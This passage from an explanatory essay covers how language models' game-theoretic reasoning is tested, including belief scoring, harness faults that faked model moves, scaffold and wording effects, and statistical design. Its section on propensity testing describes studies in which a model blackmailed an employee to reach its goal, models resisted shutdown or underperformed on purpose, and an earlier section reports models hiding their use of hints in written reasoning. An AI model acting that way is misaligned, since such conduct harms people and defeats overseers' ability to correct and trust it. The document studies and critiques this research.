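- a guessing game with a target of 0.9 times the average guess
- the 11–20 money request game, in which each of two players asks for 11 to 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus 20 more for asking for exactly one less than the other
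- a new six-by-six matrix with no name or story

The prompt specified how deeply the opponent reasoned, and the test was whether the model chose the best response. Most models could do this at considerable depth, and reasoning models did it best. Many errors in the guessing game were arithmetic.

When the models had to form their own beliefs in the guessing game, six of the eight stopped most often at level 3 or 4, although most could go deeper. They also adjusted to the opponent. In a version with a target of two-thirds of the average, o3 typically reasoned to level 2 against people but played the equilibrium against other language models. Stopping early can be the better choice, as the newspaper guessing game showed.

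In the money request game, best responses cycle and the equilibrium is a mix of the numbers from 15 to 20. Several models worked this out, but they kept choosing the same one or two numbers, even when the researchers raised the sampling temperature from 0.25 to 0.75. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli call the rules behind these choices heuristics. For example, o3-mini reasoned that all six numbers earn 20 on average against an expert and chose 15 because it was the lowest. This is a best response to its belief, but an opponent who expected 15 could exploit it by asking for 14. The opponent would receive 34 and o3-mini would receive 15.

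These models had an easier task than the ones Sobotka and colleagues tested. The prompt described how the opponent reasoned, so they didn't have to infer it from past moves. Several could also reason at length before answering.

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested how well GPT-5.4, set to medium reasoning effort, forms and uses an estimate of what its opponent believes. In their repeated hide-and-seek game, the seeker wins a point by choosing the same action as the hider and loses one otherwise. The opponents were programs that form beliefs about the other player, so the researchers knew exactly what each opponent believed. GPT-5.4 picked the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions when it relied on the game history and its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and in 96.3% when the prompt gave it the true belief.

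In the second condition, GPT-5.4 still had to work out its move from the opponent's belief. If a hiding opponent expects the seeker to choose 1, it will tend to choose 0, so the seeker should choose 0 too. A simple rule is enough for that step, but inferring the opponent's belief was much harder. In a separate test, GPT-5.4's estimates of that belief were less accurate than answering 50% every time.

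Supplying beliefs therefore helped GPT-5.4 but did not reliably help the open models. However, Sobotka and colleagues gave the open models their own decoded estimates, while Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the true beliefs. GPT-5.4 also had room to reason. For a strong model with room to reason, inferring a belief may now be harder than acting on it.

### Does written reasoning show how the model chose?

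A written explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. An unfaithful explanation can still be correct and convincing. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. A model could likewise choose option A because of its label and then write a sound argument about payoffs.

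Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli acknowledge that their analysis depends on the models' stated reasoning being faithful, and some of their data show why relying on this is risky. In the money request game, they checked whether a model's reasoning mentioned a Nash equilibrium and whether its choice fell within the equilibrium range of 15 to 20. When DeepSeek-R1 mentioned an equilibrium, its choice fell in that range in 332 of 345 cases, compared with only 103 of 466 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 may sometimes have mentioned the equilibrium only to reject it, but a tester who searched for the term would have credited both models with equilibrium reasoning.

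A model's description of its own reasoning depth can also be unreliable. In one guessing game, players chose numbers from 1,250 to 8,761. If level 0 is the midpoint, about 5,005, multiplying by 0.9 three times gives the level-3 guess, roughly 3,650. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose 3,650 in two of the published examples but labeled it level 3 in one and level 2 in the other. Researchers should therefore estimate depth from the number chosen rather than the model's label, and state the starting point they used.

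A consistent explanation can also rest on a bad belief. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to give a forecast, a best action and a move that agreed with one another. The three agreed more than 99% of the time, but the forecasts were worse than giving the same probability every time.

An improvement after adding written steps also doesn't prove that the model used them. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5.4, with its reasoning turned off, describe the opponent's strategy, predict the next move and name the best action before choosing. It gained 9 points per 50-round match as the hider against one of the more sophisticated opponents, but 1.7 as the seeker, which could be chance. They note that the model can draw on the earlier text when it chooses, but that this doesn't establish that its prediction caused the choice.

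A stronger test changes the written belief and checks whether the move changes with it. In the hide-and-seek game, Xie and colleagues replaced the opponent's true beliefs with shuffled ones. GPT-5.4's expected loss per decision was 0.30 points lower with the true beliefs, so the content of the beliefs affected its choices. In another model, which they had trained by reinforcement learning, the same swap changed only 10.3% of final actions. That model may have mostly ignored the written beliefs, but a shuffled belief can also favor the same action as the true one. A tester should therefore pick replacement beliefs that change the best response.

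Even this test covers only beliefs that someone else wrote into the prompt. It shows that the model can use such text, but not that the model's own written reasoning fully describes how it chose.

### Scoring the belief, the response and the move

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) scored beliefs and moves separately for three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played five small games with hidden information, including two kinds of poker and Liar's Dice. After each move, the researchers asked the model in a separate call how likely it thought each of the opponent's possible hidden cards or positions was. They compared this belief with the correct one for an opponent who plays the equilibrium, then checked whether the move was a best response to the stated belief.

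On average, the stated beliefs were further from the correct ones than those of a player who never updated. The moves were best responses to the stated beliefs 39 to 53% of the time, but random moves would have been best responses 36 to 38% of the time. Kingston and colleagues warn that their belief prompt described the opponent as unexploitable, while their move prompt did not describe the opponent. Some mismatches may therefore come from the prompts.

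A fuller scheme would also ask the model to name the best action given its belief. The zero-sum matrix from the start can serve as an example. Top earns 3 against Left and -1 against Right, while Bottom earns -2 against Left and 1 against Right. Suppose the column player is a program that chooses Left 60% of the time, and the prompt shows 20 past rounds with Left in 12 of them. The tester asks the model for the probability that the program will choose Left next, the best action given that probability, and a move.

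If the model's stated probability is q, Top is again worth 4q - 1 and Bottom 1 - 3q, so Top is the best response whenever q is above 2/7. The tester then gives three grades:

- **Belief:** how far q is from 0.6.
- **Response:** how much the named action loses compared with the best one, calculated with the model's own q.
- **Move:** whether the model plays the action it named.

The table shows five possible results. The last column gives the average payoff lost against the actual program, where Top earns 1.4 and Bottom earns -0.8.

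| Result | Stated q | Named action | Move | Belief error | Response loss | Move matches | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.55 | Top | Top | 0.05 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Wrong belief | 0.20 | Bottom | Bottom | 0.40 | 0 | Yes | 2.2 |
| Wrong response | 0.55 | Bottom | Bottom | 0.05 | 1.85 | Yes | 2.2 |
| Wrong move | 0.55 | Top | Bottom | 0.05 | 0 | No | 2.2 |
| Errors cancel out | 0.20 | Top | Top | 0.40 | 0.6 | Yes | 0 |

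A test that recorded only the payoff would give a model whose errors cancel out the same score as one that got everything right. It also couldn't distinguish a wrong belief from a wrong response or a wrong move, although each needs a different remedy. For example, a calculator could correct the response but not the belief.

A model can also make good moves despite poor beliefs when one action is best in most situations. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model recognised an opponent playing randomly with only 26% accuracy, yet had an 87% probability of choosing the best action. Constant defection is best against random play, and the model already tended to defect when it was unsure. Testers should therefore use games in which different beliefs lead to different actions.

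Asking the model for a prediction first can also change its move, as it did when GPT-4 played the Battle of the Sexes. To measure ordinary behaviour, a tester can collect moves in sessions that never mention beliefs, then ask for the belief and the best action in other sessions with the same description of the game. Every question needs repeated runs, because a mismatch between two single answers may be random variation. The tester should also swap the action labels, so that a preference for one letter isn't mistaken for a correct response.

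Some stated beliefs make the move impossible to grade. If the model's stated q is exactly 2/7, Top and Bottom have the same expected payoff, so either is a best response. The tester can then grade only the model's mix, by how exploitable it is.

The tester can check whether the model can use a belief by supplying one in place of the history. The model should choose Top if told there is a 60% chance of Left, and Bottom if told the chance of Left is 10%. If it chooses the same action both times, a more accurate belief won't help it.

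## Test faults that look like strategic behaviour

Comparing a model's beliefs with its moves only works if the model made the recorded moves. Pechon-Elkins and Chun checked their 2026 benchmark of 1,855 games among seven models against the raw transcripts and found thousands of recorded moves that the models had not made. The benchmark's first release had reported that the models' bluffing approached an equilibrium, that one model timed its betrayals strategically, and that rewording a game stopped models from bluffing. Pechon-Elkins and Chun have since withdrawn all three claims, which came from faults in the test.

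### The bluffing game

In Strategic Claim, two players each receive a secret value from 1 to 6 in every round. Each player then claims a value, which may be the true one or a higher one, and sets a threshold for challenging the other. A player with a threshold of 5 challenges any claim of 5 or 6, and a player with a threshold of 7 never challenges. The points for a round have three parts:

- The higher claim earns 3 points. If the claims are equal, both players earn 1.
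- A challenger gains 4 for catching a bluff and loses 2 for accusing an honest player.
- A bluffer who faces a challenge loses 4, and an honest player who faces one gains 2.

Suppose a player with a 2 claims 5 and never challenges, while the opponent honestly claims 4 and has a threshold of 5. The bluffer earns 3 for the higher claim and loses 4 to the challenge, for a total of -1, and the opponent earns 4. With a threshold of 6, the opponent would not have challenged the bluff, and the bluffer would have kept the 3 points.

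The benchmark's main measure is the share of rounds in which a player with a value of 3 or less claims more than it has.

### Moves that no model chose

Each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Reasoning models use tokens on hidden reasoning before they answer, and two of them, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5-mini, often reached the limit before writing anything. The test harness then entered a claim of 1 and a threshold of 5 and continued the game without reporting an error. This happened in 1,274 of Kimi K2 Thinking's 1,280 rows for the bluffing game and in 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's 1,280.

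A claim of 1 is never a bluff, so Kimi K2 appeared almost perfectly honest, with a bluff rate of 0.003. The rules forbid a player with a higher value from claiming 1, but the harness accepted such claims and counted them as honest. Claims below the player's true value made up 25.9% of the log, so counting illegal moves would have exposed the fault.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the harness recorded an empty answer as a defection. This affected 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 rows. Its cooperation seemed to fall from 77% to 5% over 15 rounds, which the first release described as "strategic defection timing". Kimi K2 also seemed to dominate the other models, because they mostly cooperated and a player who defects against a cooperator outscores it. Cooperation may have seemed to fall only because Kimi K2 ran out of tokens more often as the game went on. Across all seven models, 5% of answers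 were empty in the first two rounds and 15% in rounds 9 and 10.

The default was even more misleading in an auction included for comparison, where the harness replaced an unusable answer with the equilibrium bid, half the player's value. A model that failed to answer therefore scored as a perfect bidder. These replacements made up 88.8% of Kimi K2's auction rows.

These faults also distorted the results of models that had answered every time, because their opponents' moves were often defaults. The first release reported a trade-off between bluffing well and predicting a partner's confidence, with a correlation of -0.95. Only four models gave enough valid answers in both games to test this. Their ratings correlate at -0.98 when the invalid games count and at -0.36 when they don't. With four models, even a perfect correlation would have a p-value of 0.083, so the data can't show whether the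 trade-off exists.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected the results by counting a move as valid only if it matched the action they could recover from the model's raw answer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they compared empty answers with the rest, cooperation fell from 90% to 76% in the original records. Among non-empty answers, it stayed between 89% and 95% throughout.

### A wrong equilibrium target

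The first release compared the models' bluffing with a supposed equilibrium rate of 0.340. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had derived this number from payoffs that the game didn't use, including one that paid players the value they claimed. They have now solved the game as the models played it and found an equilibrium with these claims:

- A player with a 1 claims 5 or 6, each half the time.
- A player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, each half the time.
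- A player with a 3 or more is honest.

We can check one part of this by hand. The probability that a player has a 1 and claims 6 is 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, and the probability that the player has a real 6 is 1/6, so one-third of claims of 6 are bluffs. Challenging a claim of 6 earns 4 × 1/3 - 2 × 2/3 = 0 on average, so the opponent is indifferent between challenging and letting it pass, as a mixed equilibrium requires.

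Players in this equilibrium bluff with two of the three lowest values, so the bluff rate is 2/3 for values up to 3 and 1/3 over all six values. The first release mixed up these two rates. It measured bluffing only for values up to 3, where the target should have been 2/3, and the measured rate was close to 0.340 by the end of the game.

The default moves produced most of that apparent match. In rounds 9 and 10, the corrected records contain 806 cases with a value up to 3, but only 538 of them are real answers. The bluff rate among those is 0.515. The other 268 are defaults that count as honest, and including them lowers the rate to 0.515 × 538/806 = 0.344.

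Even the correct target is a weak measure of skill, because a model that never bluffed would lose little against an opponent who plays this equilibrium. A player with a 1 or 2 averages 0.25 points from its claim if it bluffs to any number from 3 to 6, and 0 if it is honest. A player with a 3 averages 0.25 whether it bluffs or not. The model would therefore lose 0.25 points in one round out of three, or about 0.08 per round, compared with an average equilibrium payoff of 1.375.

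The models that answered bluffed at rates from 10.9% for GPT-4o-mini to 73.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but Pechon-Elkins and Chun found no sign that equilibrium reasoning explains the difference. A single bluff rate fitted to each language model predicted its new choices at least as well as every equilibrium or quantal response model they tried. In the equilibrium, a player always bluffs with a 1 and never with a 3, but Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed with 50% of its 1s, 82% of its 2s and 88% of its 3s.

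### Missing data read as zero

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested whether the wording of the game changes how much models bluff. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku each played ten games against themselves with each of three prompts. The original prompt is a story about claims and challenges, the formal one reads like an academic description, and the minimal one contains little more than the payoffs.

The first release reported a bluff rate of exactly zero for both models with both new wordings. The analysis code had looked for the moves in a part of the log that the new versions left out, and when it found none, it returned 0 instead of reporting missing data. The moves themselves were in the raw records, and 1,199 of the 1,200 were valid. These are the corrected rates:

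| Wording | GPT-4o-mini | Standard error | Claude Haiku | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.079 | 0.027 | 0.588 | 0.050 |
| Formal | 0.674 | 0.049 | 0.589 | 0.050 |
| Minimal | 0.650 | 0.047 | 0.577 | 0.050 |

GPT-4o-mini bluffed about eight times as often with the new wordings, which reverses the original finding for that model, while Claude Haiku hardly changed. A tester who used only the original prompt would have concluded that Claude Haiku bluffs far more than GPT-4o-mini, but the gap disappears with either new wording.

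An interaction measures how much the effect of the wording differs between the two models. For the original and formal prompts it is

(0.674 - 0.079) - (0.589 - 0.588) = 0.594

If every move were independent, the standard error would be the square root of the four squared standard errors added together:

√(0.027² + 0.049² + 0.050² + 0.050²) ≈ 0.09

The interaction would then be more than six times its standard error. But moves within one game are not independent, because players react to earlier rounds. In the worst case, a whole game would carry no more information than a single move, leaving ten observations per condition. The standard error would then be about 0.28, and the interaction would still be about twice that. The two models very probably respond differently to the wording, though the size of the difference is less certain than the table suggests.

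The reason for GPT-4o-mini's change is also unclear, since the prompts differ in more than their story. Only the original uses the word "bluff", and it includes an example of bluffing. The two new versions show the claims permitted in the current round, such as 2 to 6 for a player with a 2, while the original always gives the range as 1 to 6 and explains that players can't claim less than they have. GPT-4o-mini may have reacted to the word, the example or the displayed range, which makes it easier to see that a higher claim is allowed. To separate the effects of the story, the word with its example, and the displayed range, a researcher would need to test all eight combinations.

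### When a scaffold hides the answer options

A scaffold can also change the question without the tester noticing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on questions about social bias, common misconceptions, flattery and when to refuse a request. None of these are games, but the study is much larger than any comparison of scaffolds on games described so far. It analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses it collected.

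The exclusions included 625 empty responses, which Gringras left out instead of filling in. Of these, 519 had reached the limit for scaffolded replies, which a configuration error had set to 1,024 tokens instead of the planned 2,048.

Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. In the first, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the second, another copy of the model criticises the answer before the model revises it. These two scaffolds each lowered the average share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, from 75.9% to about 75%. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into sub-questions, has separate calls to the model (the workers) answer them, and combines the results. It lowered the share by 7.3 points.

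Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the workers in map-reduce rarely saw the options. In a sample of 423 worker prompts, only 8 contained anything that looked like an answer option. To see how much this mattered, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt for 200 of the questions about bias and misconceptions. The table shows the number of safe answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Loss recovered |
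|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or 60%. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so some of the gain may come from that instruction. The 60% can't be applied directly to the 7.3 points either, because these questions come from the two benchmarks where map-reduce lowered scores the most, and on the refusal questions map-reduce raised the score.

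A scaffold for games could lose information in the same way. If one call asks the model to predict a rival's move but leaves out the rival's payoffs, a bad prediction is not evidence that the model reasons badly about other players.

The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. On the flattery questions, which test whether a model resists the user's stated opinion, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. The critic's average effect was also small, but on bias questions where the passage contained the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% because models more often replied that they couldn't tell.

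### Choosing an option or writing an answer

In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same questions with and without answer options. Without options, the share of good answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on flattery, from 79.3% to 85.0% on misconceptions and from 94.3% to 99.2% on bias. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the share fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. The format also changed which model scored highest on flattery, from GPT-5.2 with options (57.1%) to Claude Opus 4.6 without them (75.0%).

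Gringras scored the two formats differently, using a program to extract the chosen option and another language model to judge the written answers, so some of the gap could come from a lenient judge. In the main study, Gringras found that replacing the model judge with a program that looked for refusal keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

A test of strategic reasoning that accepts only A or B as an answer is easy to score, but it prevents the model from proposing a mixed strategy.

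### Formatting, or rigid scoring?

Even spacing and punctuation can affect a score. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, using 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks and models such as LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5, all long out of date. They changed only the prompt's format, such as separators, spacing and capital letters. Pechon-Elkins and Chun cite the study's largest result, a spread of 76 percentage points in one model's accuracy. Sclar and colleagues recommend testing several plausible formats and reporting the range.

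Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind the negotiation workflow) compared scoring methods on six benchmarks, giving seven models each question in 12 wordings. For multiple-choice questions, the usual method checks which option the model gives the highest probability as the next text, without reading a written answer. This can go wrong if the model would have phrased its answer differently. The paper compared this method with letting the model answer freely and having another model judge whether the answer was correct.

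Under the usual scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, on school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The paper gives the range under the judge as 0.17, which must be a mistake, because 12 scores with that range have a standard deviation of at least 0.035. A range of 0.017 would fit the reported standard deviation.

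The ranking of models also became more stable. For the four open models on the science questions, the average rank correlation between wordings (1 means the models are in the same order) rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so some instability remained there even with better scoring.

The problem is scoring that rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, and fixing it doesn't always require a model judge. On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and the rankings were as stable as with the judge (0.96 for both).

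This objection doesn't explain every effect of wording. All 600 of GPT-4o-mini's moves in the corrected bluffing experiment matched its raw answers, so its jump from 0.079 to 0.674 was a real change in what it chose. Much of the option-order effect in GT-HarmBench, where the models had to pick between two named options, was probably also a real change in choice.

A model's average score can also stay steady while its answers to individual questions change with the wording. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model per benchmark. For 27% of the questions, the same model was right with some wordings and wrong with others, and on GPQA the figure was 48%. The models always chose their most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain these changes. Such gains and losses largely cancel out over hundreds of questions, but they can't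 in a test built on a single payoff matrix, where one change of wording may reverse the result.

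## Controlling for elicitation in an evaluation

An evaluation can record every move correctly and still lead to the wrong conclusion if the test doesn't fit the claim. Suppose a company wants a model to set production for one of the chip makers. The tester could claim that the model can work out the most profitable quantity, which is about capability, or that it will cut production when a rival hints at doing the same, which is about propensity. These claims need different prompts, so the tester has to choose a claim before writing any prompts.

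### Testing a capability

To find out what a model can do, testers try to get the best performance they can from it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, including prompts that encourage strategic thinking, tools such as a Python interpreter, picking the best of several answers, and scaffolds. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance by about the same amount as using five to twenty times more training compute.

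The best score testers reach is only a lower bound on a model's capability, because a better prompt might still raise it. This makes it hard to show that a model can't do something.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk* proposes a partial solution, which is to compare the testers with the people who might use the model. If the testers have more skill and time, and can use the same published methods, then those people probably can't elicit anything the testers couldn't. In the post's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for terrorists who act alone. The contractors can't match the whole open-source community, but they can adopt the methods it publishes. By the same reasoning, a month of failed attempts by experienced testers is good evidence about what a sales manager will get from a pricing assistant, but weak evidence about what a specialist trading firm will get.

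A high score has a different weakness, since the scaffold may have supplied the strategy itself.

### Testing a propensity

Prompts that push a model toward a result should not be used to support claims about what the model tends to do. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make this criticism of research on "scheming", in which AI models covertly and strategically pursue goals that their developers don't want. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unknowingly been cueing the signs they hoped to see.

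One AI study put a model in a fictional company where it could reach its goal by blackmailing an employee over an affair. The researchers themselves say the story ruled out other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the model can resort to blackmail, but point out that we don't know whether it would in a less contrived story.

They also object to missing controls. In another study, models answered questions about hazardous topics correctly or incorrectly, as the prompt instructed. The paper warned governments that models might strategically underperform, but a model that simply follows instructions would give the same results.

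A good control keeps the structure of the situation but removes the feature thought to cause the behavior. In some studies, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless version of that conflict, in which the prompt tells the model to recommend one dessert but also says that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over dessert, its wavering over shutdown is not evidence that it avoids being shut down.

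A leading prompt for the chip maker might mention collapsing profits, a board that accepts no excuses and a rival who has hinted at restraint. If the model cuts production, any of these details could be the reason. The tester should remove them one at a time, and run a range of plain prompts like those the company will use.

A serious objection to relying on ordinary prompts is that a rare behaviour may still matter. Something a model does once in 10,000 conversations will happen about 100 times a day if it has a million conversations a day, yet an ordinary test would probably miss it. If the behaviour never appears in n independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), so 300 clean runs rule out only rates above 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs. Finding out whether the behaviour is possible at all takes far fewer runs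 with a suggestive prompt.

Summerfield and colleagues agree that single cases can point to worst-case risks, but they want to know whether a case recurs. A tennis player who calls a good serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and one point isn't enough to tell which. They also argue that high stakes don't justify a lower standard of evidence. This seems right for measurement. An alarming transcript is a good reason to run a larger test, and sometimes to take precautions before it is finished, but we can't estimate from the transcript how often the behavior occurs.

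### Changing each part separately

Many of the studies described earlier changed several things at once, such as the story and the goal, and so couldn't tell which one mattered. A factorial design avoids this by testing every combination of the changes. It starts from a neutral baseline, which for the chip decision could be an unnamed payoff table, a stated goal and no advice about how to think. The tester then picks an alternative for each part:

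| Part | Baseline | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Payoff table | Story about two chip makers |
| Instruction | Choose an action | Predict the other player's action, then choose |
| Scaffold | One call to the model | Separate calls for the prediction and the choice |
| Answer format | Pick from two options | Write an answer freely |

Two versions of each of four parts give 16 combinations. The stated goal stays the same in all of them, because changing it can change which action is correct. When the instruction and the scaffold overlap, as they do here, the tester has to define each combination in advance. Without the instruction, a single call just asks for a choice, while separate calls could ask the model to summarise the rules and then choose.

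A model's preference for one letter or position can look like strategic reasoning. To control for this, the tester can randomise the action labels, the order of the options and the model's seat (row or column player) for every game, and record the draw. A preference for the label A then adds noise equally to every condition.

The set of games should also include altered ones that catch a remembered answer or a habit of always defecting.

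### Tuning on some games and testing on others

Testers rarely get a prompt right the first time, but trying many prompts and reporting the best score can overstate how well that prompt works. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 50 moves each, and all 20 have a true success rate of 50%. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the highest of the 20 will be about 63% on average. On new games, the prompt that scored highest will average 50%.

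The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), calls the failure to use separate data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The network brings together public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Following the UK institute's protocol, it advises splitting the test items into three sets that don't overlap:

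- two to five items for trying things out by hand
- 70 to 80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings
- 20 to 30% for the final evaluation, which testers don't look at until they have finished tuning

The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb because the number of items in a set is usually what matters. For games, the split also has to separate types of game. If both sets consist of Prisoner's Dilemmas with different payoffs, tuning may select a prompt that merely pushes the model towards defecting, and that prompt will also pass the final test. Including a Stag Hunt or an unnamed payoff matrix in the evaluation set would reveal the problem.

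According to the network, a comparison of models should always use the same scoring, but the prompts need to match only when the question is about the prompts. To learn what each model can do, the tester should tune a prompt for each. The tester must then put equal effort into each model, because if one gets 20 attempts at a good prompt and another gets only one, the first has an advantage, even on new games. A tester can fix the number of prompts, the working hours and the token limit in advance.

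A scaffold should be compared with a plain prompt that gets the same number of model calls. In the recursive method that Zhang and colleagues tested on guessing games, one decision at K = 3 takes 21 calls. A fair comparison would run the plain prompt 21 times and combine the answers, for example by taking the median guess.

### A sham prompt

Adding a reasoning procedure also makes the prompt longer, gives the model more to write and may suggest that the question is hard. Any of these could change the score even if the procedure's strategic content has no effect. A tester can compare the procedure with a sham prompt of equal length, much as drug trials compare a drug with a placebo.

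If the real procedure tells the model to list the actions, predict the other player's reply and compare the payoffs, the sham might tell it to restate the question, describe the table's layout and check its spelling. The sham should require about as much writing as the real procedure, because a model can use written text as working space. It should not have the model restate the payoffs, since copying them out may itself help the model read them.

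Suppose the success rate is 50% at baseline, 56% with the sham procedure and 60% with the real one. The real procedure scores 10 points above the baseline, but its strategic content accounts for only the 4 points it adds over the sham.

### What a score is made of

The results of such an experiment fit a simple equation:

score = model + framing + model-by-framing + game + error

Here is an invented example with two models, showing how often each one chose the best response:

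| | Story | Payoff table | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model X** | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| **Model Y** | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| **Average** | 55% | 75% | 65% |

The terms of the equation are as follows:

- **Model** is the model's average over all framings, which is 60 for X and 70 for Y.
- **Framing** is how far a framing moves the average model. The story lowers the overall average by 10 points and the table raises it by 10.
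- **Model-by-framing** is the interaction, or how far one model's response to a framing differs from the average response. For X with the story, the first two terms give 60 - 10 = 50, but X scored 40, so the interaction is -10. For Y with the story it is +10.
- **Game** is how much easier or harder one game is than the others. Using the same games in every condition stops an easy set from flattering one of them.
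- **Error** is whatever is left, including the randomness in a model's answers.

The interaction makes a ranking unreliable. Y is better than X with the story but worse with the table, so a tester who used only one framing would report a clear winner whichever framing they chose. Further terms for the instruction, the scaffold and the answer format work the same way.

Percentages can't go below 0 or above 100, so statisticians usually add up the terms on another scale, the logarithm of the odds, and convert the result back to a percentage. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US government's standards institute, NIST, demonstrates this approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

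NIST also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Readers can confuse the two when they see a single score. Ten thousand runs of one Stag Hunt would measure a model's play in that game very precisely but reveal little about its play in coordination games in general, which a tester would need many games to measure.

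Similar average scores can also come from different kinds of inconsistency. In NIST's data, a set of models scored about 83% both on word problems about a small table of penguins and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the penguin problems, the models answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. In a game test, that pattern would suggest that a model can handle some games and not others. The pattern on the logic problems, where repeated answers to the same question varied more, would suggest that the model's answer to any given game is partly luck.

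### How many games a test needs

Suppose a model picks the best response in 50% of moves at baseline, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 60%. By the usual standard, the test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and should detect a real rise of this size 80% of the time (80% power). If all moves are independent, the number needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 - 0.5)² = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 384

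The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much single moves vary, and the last bracket is the difference to detect. Because the formula squares that difference, small effects take many moves to detect. Telling the sham's 56% from the real procedure's 60% would take about 2,380 moves per condition.

These figures are too low for repeated games, because moves within one game are not independent. With m moves per game and a correlation of r between any two of them, the tester has to multiply the number of moves by

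1 + (m - 1) × r

For ten moves per game and a correlation of 0.2, this is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The test then needs 384 × 2.8 ≈ 1,075 moves per condition, or 108 games.

Longer games add little information. At this correlation, a game of ten moves carries as much information as 3.6 independent moves, and a game of 100 moves carries as much as 4.8. The limit is 1/0.2 = 5 independent moves, however long the game lasts, so the tester should add games instead of rounds.

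Many of the experiments described earlier were small by this standard. Ong used 20 independent runs per condition for the flipped Prisoner's Dilemma, which is barely enough to detect a rise from 30% to 70%.

A factorial design needs fewer games than changing one part at a time, because every game counts towards all four comparisons. For framing, half the games use the story and half use the payoff table. About 216 games, or 14 for each of the 16 combinations, are enough to detect a 10-point average effect of any of the four parts. Changing one part at a time would take 540 games, 108 in each of five conditions.

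But an average effect can mislead when interactions are large, and interactions are harder to detect. Suppose the story raises one model from 50% to 60% and leaves another at 50%. To detect that difference, the tester needs about 776 independent moves for each model with each framing. With ten correlated moves per game, that is 218 games for each of the four combinations of model and framing, four times the total needed for a single comparison.

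Splitting games between tuning and testing increases the number needed. If the evaluation set must contain 108 different games and makes up 20 to 30% of the total, the tester needs 360 to 540 games in total. A program that generates games, such as the one behind GENSTRAT, makes this practical.

### A controlled comparison of scaffolds

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a factorial test of this kind on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that call for web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The tasks have no opponents, so they are evidence about scaffolds and not about strategic reasoning. Five models, among them Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5, faced the same 139 questions up to three times with each of three scaffolds:

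- ReAct, the loop of reasoning and tool use described earlier
- a team of three roles, with a planner that divides up the task, an actor that carries out the parts and a rater that checks progress
- a plan-first scaffold, in which the model writes a plan without tools and a fresh prompt then carries it out

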